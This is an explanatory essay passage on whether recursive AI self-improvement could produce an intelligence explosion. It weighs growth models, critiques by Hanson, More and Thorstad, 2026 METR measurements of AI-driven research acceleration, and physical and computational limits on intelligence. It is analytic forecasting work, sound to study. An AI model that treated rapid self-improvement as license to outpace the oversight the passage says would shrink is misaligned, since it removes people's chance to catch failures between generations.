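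Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time A takes to double. In the sequence that reached 3,263,442, A doubled almost eleven times in the final year, so the doubling time had fallen to about 34 days. It would keep falling towards zero, but A would never reach infinity in a finite time, because each round would still take a year. A forecaster who watched only the doubling time would wrongly expect a singularity.

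Ord concludes that growth is faster than exponential but never infinite by default, whereas the smooth models had made such growth look like a curiosity. How much this matters depends on whether generation times could fall towards zero, and he gives good reasons to think they could not. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites its *scaffold*, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. But improving the scaffold soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips takes decades. Self-improvement might greatly shorten each of these times, but each would probably still have some minimum.

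### Adding a floor and a ceiling

A minimum time per round removes the infinity from the original series of doublings, though growth would still seem fast to people living through it. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The next should take three weeks, but if no round can take less than a month, the computers double once a month from then on. They are 32 times as fast as at the start after 46.5 months, and 64 times as fast at four years, when the original series would have made them infinitely fast. The factor is about 262,000 at five years and about a billion at six.

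This growth is exponential because each round multiplies speed by the same factor. If each round instead added the same amount of speed, the floor would make the growth linear.

A ceiling flattens the curve. Take the example with r = 1.5, which becomes infinite at four years, and suppose that A can't exceed 10,000. One way to write this is

dA/dt = 0.5A^1.5 × (1 − A/10,000)

While A is small, the bracket is almost 1 and has little effect. As A nears 10,000, the bracket shrinks to zero and progress stops. At 3.6 years A is about 98, compared with 100 when there is no ceiling. At four years it is about 7,000, and a month later it has reached 9,900. With the ceiling, A climbs very steeply around the date when it would otherwise have become infinite, then levels off immediately afterward.

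Any of several things could limit how far self-improvement goes, from the laws of physics to a shortage of training data. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. A system could also become too large or complex to improve further.

He thinks that a real explosion might meet the floor before the ceiling and so pass through four phases:

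1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems do more and more of it, the generation time falls, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling, and the curve levels off.

A hyperbola could fit the second phase well. Anyone who extended it past that phase would wrongly predict an infinity in finite time, because the process then becomes exponential again.

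### Infinity in the model and in the world

The predicted date of one prominent finite-time singularity has already passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that they fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates and found that growth was accelerating. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. On their curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. The curve matched the real population until the 1990s and then overshot it. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date.

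Von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population in check, according to Rocha (2026) in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. The exact day, his birthday, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

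The population curve would have failed even with unlimited food. Pregnancy lasts nine months, so no human population can double every six months, but the equation didn't include a minimum generation time. People began having smaller families long before that limit mattered. The infinity was a sound reason to expect that something would break the trend before about 2026, but it was no basis for predicting what would break it or when.

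The same holds for models of AI. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Like Sandberg, he thinks a model can be good without holding all the way to t*, provided it fits better than equally simple alternatives before then. In the example with a ceiling, the hyperbola is accurate to within 2% while capability grows almost a hundredfold.

As with a logistic curve, measurements from the first 3.6 years would barely reveal the ceiling. Ord shows that measurements over any finite stretch can neither prove that a singularity is coming nor rule it out, because the conditions for a singularity concern the whole course of growth, and later growth can make up for a slow stretch. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This looks hyperbolic, but if the pattern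 continued, capability would grow about 310-fold in the first year and never become infinite.

Anbar Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement, and propose that AI developers estimate r from their own records of capability and resources. An estimate above 1 would be some evidence of an explosion, but only within the range it covers. They also propose limiting the power a system can draw, which is more robust because the limit would still apply as capability rose. Ord suggests that leading AI companies report their generation times.

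Some trends can reach infinity without breaking down, because the infinity comes from the choice of scale. Suppose a system makes four errors a day, and this number falls by one each year. The average time between errors is six hours at the start, a day after three years, ten days after 3.9 years and infinite after four. This is an exact hyperbola, but at t* the only change is that the errors stop. Ord compares this to the spurious infinity at a black hole's horizon.

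He thinks one popular measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR sets, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky also applies here, since even unlimited computing power would not guarantee good judgement in fields where nobody can score answers automatically.

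None of this means that recursive self-improvement would be slow or safe. Ord notes that if AI systems made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to notice what had gone wrong with one generation of systems before the next arrived.

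## Would each round of improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Whether recursive self-improvement takes off or fades away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Suppose one round makes an AI system 10% better at designing AI systems. If every later round also adds 10%, the system is almost 14,000 times as good after a hundred rounds. If each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), the system never gets beyond 2.7 times its starting level. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the round number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), capability grows without limit, but the first million rounds multiply it by only about 4.2.

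### Proportionality and recalcitrance

Chalmers rests his argument on the *proportionality thesis* that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains never shrink. Chalmers thought they would more likely grow. His evidence was Alan Turing, who he thought had only modestly more design ability than an average person, yet helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

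Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divided the problem into two quantities. *Optimisation power* is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Then

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Let I be the intelligence of a system that does its own design work, and let its optimisation power be proportional to I. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and I becomes infinite at a finite date. Bostrom's worked example uses the last assumption. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that intelligence in that example doubles in 7.5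 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom defended the assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He also allowed for better software, and supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months under a roughly constant research effort. If so, the same effort produced ever larger gains in capacity, and recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I.

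### Hanson's one-off jump

Hanson had attacked this kind of reasoning in the 1998 debate. He described an engineer whose only task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets smarter, the rounds shorten and intelligence becomes infinite, much as speed does in the speed explosion. Hanson expected the task to get harder, because engineers would make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because design tasks had become harder too.

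He also objected as an economist that faster minds would make some kinds of production cheaper only once, causing a single jump in world output but not necessarily faster growth afterwards. Hanson granted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but said this would have been going on for millennia and gave no reason to expect a sudden break. On the mailing list he added that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and had hardly sped up during a century of ever faster computers.

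Another participant, Hal Finney, replied that computers might still have made up too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter. This is a fair answer to the historical examples. A faster chip in 1998 helped chip designers but did not create more of them, whereas a company whose researchers are AI systems can use faster chips to run more researchers. Hanson is right that a single gain brings a single jump, so an intelligence explosion would require each jump to cause another at least as large.

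### More's surge

Max More had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he saw no reason they should quickly go far beyond it. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and have not managed to raise it. A machine that merely thinks faster than one person has little advantage over a community of people who divide the work. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

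Max More especially doubted that a superintelligence would change the world suddenly. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity noticeably improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

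His argument is strongest when there are only a few such machines. He accepted that millions of fast minds working together would bring some impressively quick improvements, though still no radical break. The case with millions is the relevant one, because an AI company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. But more minds do not make experiments finish sooner or governments and customers decide faster.

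Benford, a physicist and novelist, put the objection in mathematical terms. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that in practice there always is one. But the term removes the infinity only if it grows about as steeply as the feedback. For example, if the feedback is A², so that dA/dt = A², capability A goes from 1 to infinity in one year. With a drag of A/2, the equation becomes dA/dt = A² − A/2, and A still becomes infinite, after 1.39 years.

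### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours. Few things grow like that, so he thinks anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence.

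Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval in the United States for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity dropped eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

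These figures show that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion can still happen if they do not get harder to find too quickly. In Jones's growth model, λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers doubles permanently, technology A ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. The *returns ratio* λ/β is the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort eventually produces.

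Let A again be the efficiency of AI researchers, so that doubling A doubles their number. Growth accelerates only if the returns ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 0.5, one doubling of researchers leads to half a doubling more, then a quarter, then an eighth, and growth fades out as the total approaches two doublings. If the ratio is 1.2, the first doubling leads to 1.2 more, then 1.44, then 1.73, and so on.

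Thorstad's own example, semiconductors, falls well above this line. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it went through 21.5 doublings, or about a three-million-fold increase. The returns ratio is therefore roughly 5, meaning that each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of the transistor count, even though ideas got harder to find.

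The same arithmetic weakens part of Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Thorstad is right that the research effort behind Moore's law was not constant, but he concludes that recalcitrance rose. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling, and for hardware that fell. By 2014, companies were adding about three million times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000.

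A high ratio for chips does not prove that AI research has one. Chip companies also spent vast sums on factories, which AI researchers cannot replace by thinking. The ratio can fall over time, so a value above 1 today would not guarantee a lasting explosion. But the eighteen-fold drop in productivity, which Thorstad calls unsustainable, would not by itself stop an intelligence explosion.

### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

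Thorstad has a better argument against treating transistors as a measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds implausible. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point in 1998, when he wrote that running the program for a small insect's mind with a million times the computing power would only produce a lot of very fast insects.

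How much the survey proves depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess strength is usually given in Elo points, which Ord points out are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. Gaining 400 points multiplies a program's odds against the same opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds, which rise by a third each year. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

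The useful scale for self-improvement is how much AI research a system can do. Ord notes that Davidson and colleagues used this scale in a 2026 model. They assumed that AI systems already do research as well as people and measured only how cheaply the systems run. In 2025, Eth and Davidson had studied a different loop, in which each generation of systems shortens the time needed to train the next. They did not expect this loop to continue indefinitely.

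Economists have also applied the idea to the whole economy. A commenter on Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In the models they discuss, growth can be hyperbolic even with strong diminishing returns to research, provided AI can do most kinds of valuable work and its owners can turn the extra output into more AI workers. A defender of Thorstad replied that he never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They are one of his five reasons for doubt, and he finds the opposing arguments too weak to overcome those reasons.

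### Bottlenecks

An economy or a laboratory can also slow down because one part of the work can't be sped up. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, describes a process in which nine-tenths of the steps can go faster and one-tenth cannot. Making the nine-tenths ten times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster. Making them a hundred times faster makes it only 9.2 times faster, and however fast they become, the whole process can't become more than ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories are likely candidates for the slow tenth.

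Two commenters on Harris's summary thought this argument went too far. One argued that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, and asked why bottlenecks had not stopped AI systems from surpassing people at chess and Go. The other pointed out that the ingredients of AI progress can partly replace one another, so developers short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This commenter still thought data was the most plausible bottleneck, because methods for generating it may not work.

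The answer depends mainly on how far labour can replace computing power, since AI researchers need both to develop and test ideas. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. If computing power stays fixed, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the output, and more labour always helps. But an explosion then requires a returns ratio above 2 instead of 1, because it takes two doublings of labour to double output. If researchers instead need a fixed amount of computing power for each useful idea, extra labour soon adds nothing, and an explosion requires more computers.

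### How strong are the arguments for an explosion?

Thorstad thinks that Chalmers's example of Turing shows at most that the proportionality thesis held at one moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. An intelligence explosion requires the thesis to hold through a long series of improvements. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design the computer.

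Bostrom had several other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, once people had copied a human brain in software, they might quickly simplify it, and a system could learn a great deal by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but thinks the gains would be small. He points out that people already have the Library of Congress and that it has helped them only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggested that programmers might be a single insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but sees no evidence for it.

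One of Harris's commenters objected that Thorstad never makes clear what would persuade him, short of an intelligence explosion already under way. The same commenter thought that people must be close to the least intelligent beings capable of designing something more intelligent, since evolution gave them science as a by-product of toolmaking and social life. If so, machines could become much more intelligent than people, but we could not infer how quickly. Thorstad's objections to Chalmers and Bostrom are stronger than his claim that an explosion is improbable. An explosion could still happen even if their arguments for it are weak, and his figures for research productivity are compatible with either outcome.

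### Measurements from 2026

Thorstad published his paper before AI systems did much AI research. By late 2026, they were doing enough of it that outsiders could look for the feedback directly.

The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measured the length of each task by timing people with relevant expertise. The time horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

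That is a tenfold increase each year. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, so progress has clearly sped up. But the blog post *METR Time Horizons* had reported tenfold yearly growth earlier in 2026. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By November growth had not slowed, but it was no faster than the post had reported. Growth with a constant doubling time is also only exponential. The measure reflects everything companies put into their models, including money and chips, so it cannot isolate the contribution of AI researchers.

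METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to doing that, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Over eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. For models from all developers combined, the figure was 1.4.

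METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in the rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

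Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much extra research labour lies behind a doubled pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for total progress to double.
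2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. After several months it might be ten times the old level.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's tenfold figure. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had warned that staff surveys of this kind are weak evidence, because samples are small and people judge their own speed-up badly. Cotra's figure also can't be used to prove that returns diminish, because it assumes they do. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a one-off jump of the kind Hanson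 described would also double the pace, so we can't tell from a single doubling whether the acceleration is compounding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, broke the feedback into three stages and assessed the new evidence for each. Better AI systems have to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more research despite limited computing power, and the research has to produce better AI systems. He became much more confident about the first stage. The second stage gained some support because the pace had doubled without faster growth in computing power, which ruled out the strictest bottleneck theories, but experiments could still run short of computing power later. His view of the third stage changed only a little. Overall, he moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion after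 it, which he thought "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expected automation to make progress two to three times faster.

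## Is there an upper limit to intelligence?

Even if each round of self-improvement makes the next one easier, the process could still reach a limit. The laws of physics restrict how much computing a given amount of matter can do. There are also problems that no computer can solve, however fast it is. And intelligence might have a maximum, as skill at noughts and crosses does. A child who has learned to play that game perfectly will draw against the fastest computer. A limit of one kind doesn't imply the others, since even an infinitely fast computer could not play better than the child.

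### How much can a kilogram of matter compute?

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculated the limits physics sets on a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop. These limits depend on a few constants of nature, so he didn't have to guess at future technology.

Energy limits a computer's speed. For each operation, some part of the computer has to change from one state to a clearly different one, such as from 0 to 1. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer with total energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors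 does not raise the total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

Memory depends on how many distinct physical states the computer can take. Lloyd estimated that a litre of pure radiation could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. To use all of them, the computer would have to convert its whole mass into energy at more than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares the resulting memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

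The speed of light limits how well the parts can work together. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit could flip about ten billion times. The parts would therefore do most of their computing without exchanging information. Squeezing the computer into a smaller space shortens the delay, but only until the computer becomes a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of about 10^−27 metres, could hold only 4 × 10^16 bits, and would evaporate after roughly 10^−19 seconds.

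Lloyd did not expect anyone to build such a machine. Just to get rid of its errors, it would have to give off heat at 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He thought a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second, compared with about 10^10 for the laptops of his day. Some quantum computers already store bits on atomic nuclei, as Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe*.

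### Does the physical limit matter?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo used limits of this kind to argue that computing cannot keep growing exponentially. He wrote that, under known physics, information processing depends on the number of particles within reach. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have spread at most t light years in every direction, through a volume that grows as t³. Szabo thought the resources would probably grow more slowly than this because space is mostly empty.

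Any exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, so its resources double each time the duration of its expansion rises by 26%. The next doubling takes 260 years after a thousand years of expansion, and 260,000 years after a million.

Szabo's argument shows that growth must slow down but not that it must stop, because t³ has no ceiling. The case for a ceiling also depends on the fact that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, distant galaxies will recede too fast for anything sent from Earth ever to reach them, so the supply of reachable matter is finite.

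One reader replied to Szabo that the limit is so high that it might as well be infinite. Even if Lloyd's figures were wrong by many orders of magnitude, Moore's law would still have many doublings to go. At a doubling every two years, going from 10^10 operations per second to 10^40 would take about 200 years. This reply is less convincing if AI systems speed up the growth, because at a tenfold increase every year it would take only thirty years.

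Physics gives no reason to expect machines to stop near human level. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is at least 10^24 times higher, although the units are not quite comparable.

Adding matter is a less reliable way to make a single mind more intelligent. A signal would take almost 17 minutes to cross a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit. The computer's distant parts would have to work alone for long stretches, so it would resemble a civilisation more than a person.

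### Problems that defeat every computer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that somebody had a program H that always answered correctly. They could then write a program D that does the following:

1. D takes the text of any program as its input.
2. It uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
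3. If H predicts that the program would stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that the program would run forever, D stops.

When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H is therefore wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the assumption that it always answers correctly.

As a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out, this argument covers infinitely many algorithms. These include algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, so the argument would also apply to a superintelligence, provided that the superintelligence is a kind of computer. Hutter assumes that everything in nature is a kind of computer, in the sense that a sufficiently powerful ordinary computer could simulate it.

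Turing proved only that no single method works for every program, and people can often settle individual cases. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and stop only if it found one. In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-generated proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The search program would therefore run forever.

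Other problems are solvable but unavoidably slow. According to the *time hierarchy theorem* (1965), giving computers substantially more time always lets them solve some problems they couldn't solve before. If n is the length of the input, some problems take about n³ steps and no algorithm can solve them in n². Others take about 2^n steps, and no algorithm can solve them in *polynomial time*, meaning within some fixed power of n. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. The program D runs each program for the allotted time and then gives the opposite answer, so no program that works within that time can match D on every input.

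In the 1998 debate, Michael Nielsen gave Succinct Circuit Value as an example of a slow problem that would constrain even a dominant AI. A logic circuit combines zeros and ones through simple gates, and a computer can easily work out the result from the circuit's full diagram. In Nielsen's problem, the computer gets only a short description of an exponentially larger circuit. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no ordinary computer can solve this problem in polynomial time.

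The theorem does not imply the same for quantum computers, although Nielsen wrote that this had been proved. As Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026), an ordinary computer with a polynomial amount of memory can solve any problem that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time, though perhaps very slowly. A fast quantum solution to Nielsen's problem would therefore mean that polynomial memory is enough to solve every problem solvable in exponential time. Most computer scientists doubt that, but the hierarchy theorem does not exclude it. Nielsen's conclusion about quantum computers is probably right, but it depends on an unproved assumption.

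For problems that take exponential time, even huge gains in speed achieve little. The table shows the largest input a computer can handle in one second, depending on how many steps the problem takes.

| Steps needed | Laptop of Lloyd's day (10^10 per second) | Kilogram of ordinary matter (10^40 per second) | Lloyd's ultimate limit (5.4 × 10^50 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 2,154 | 2 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^16 |
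| 2^n (every combination of n yes-or-no choices) | 33 | 132 | 168 |
| n! (every ordering of n things) | 13 | 34 | 41 |

In the middle row, a speedup of forty orders of magnitude raises n only from 33 to 168. If designing a better mind were a problem of this kind, with no shortcuts, recursive self-improvement would stall long before it reached the physical limits. But engineers rarely need the best possible design, and they can often find a good one without an exhaustive search.

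### Limits that rested on conjecture

Many claims that a problem is hard are unproven. The best-known case is the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One problem in NP is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Checking one choice is quick, but n variables allow 2^n choices.

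If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, finding a solution would be about as easy as checking one. A computer could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open. It may also matter less than it once did, because Fortnow sees AI systems doing much of what people had hoped to get from P = NP. He asks what remains apart from breaking codes.

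In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Other researchers used it to derive limits on many other problems. For example, one can find k people who all know one another in a group of n by trying every set of k people, which takes about n^k steps. If the hypothesis is true, no method can do much better.

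In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any positive constant c, however small, it falls below cn once n is large enough. The refutation removes the support for limits that researchers had derived from the hypothesis, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The algorithm does not help with every problem in NP. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still take about 2^n steps.

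The refutation makes no practical difference. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Even Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which could store about 2^104 bits, could not hold a problem that large.

The episode does show how weak the evidence for a supposed limit can be. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed such conjectures. One conjecture is that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. Gasarch believed it because many people had failed to find a faster method, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. His only other reason was his own opinion. Failed attempts show how hard a problem is for the people who tried, but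 they are a poor guide to what a more intelligent mind could do, whereas Turing's proof applies to any computer.

AI systems have also proved new limits. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson explains that the result concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers much like the determinant, but without the minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a table with n rows grows faster than any fixed power of n.

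Matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, is a clearer example of progress reaching a proven limit. The school method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch reports that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026 and that OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that any method built from the four operations of arithmetic needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent cannot fall further for such methods. The proof does not cover methods that work on the individual bits of the numbers, which might still do better.

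### A scale with a maximum

None of these limits directly concerns intelligence, which people would first have to define as a quantity. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007. In words, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The symbols mean the following:

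- π is the *agent*, the person or machine whose intelligence is in question.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ.

An environment could be a board game, a maze or a simulated world. Simpler environments get more weight. One that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty has a weight of about a millionth. With a suitable way of writing the programs, the weights add up to no more than 1. Since no reward exceeds 1, Υ cannot exceed 1 either.

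Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Its score is still below 1 because no agent can know in advance which environment it is in. One environment might reward an agent for pressing the left button first, and another for pressing the right. Ord likewise writes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

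Nobody can build AIXI. To weigh every environment, it would have to know which programs keep producing output and which get stuck, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can determine this for every program. A real machine could only approach AIXI's score.

Hutter infers that, at face value, an intelligence explosion is impossible. He compares the situation to chess, where a perfect strategy exists because a computer could in principle search every line of play to the end, though the search is far too large for any real machine. Suppose that perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and that programs improve steadily, reaching 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. If this score I is replaced with 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, since a program that scores 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect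 one.

Hutter does not treat the matter as settled. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survives. The real world is also far richer than chess, perhaps without limit, and he allows that the true scale of intelligence might then be unbounded. Even if intelligence has a maximum, the rapid rise that Chalmers has in mind could still happen, as long as that maximum is far enough above human ability.

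Υ is a poor guide to how much intelligence could improve, because it gives complex environments very little weight. An environment that takes forty bits to describe has a weight of about a trillionth, and a hospital or a parliament would take vastly more bits. A machine could therefore become far better than people at medicine and politics while its Υ hardly changed. The score also depends on the programming language used to define K, and two reasonable languages can rank the same two agents differently.

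### One scale or many?

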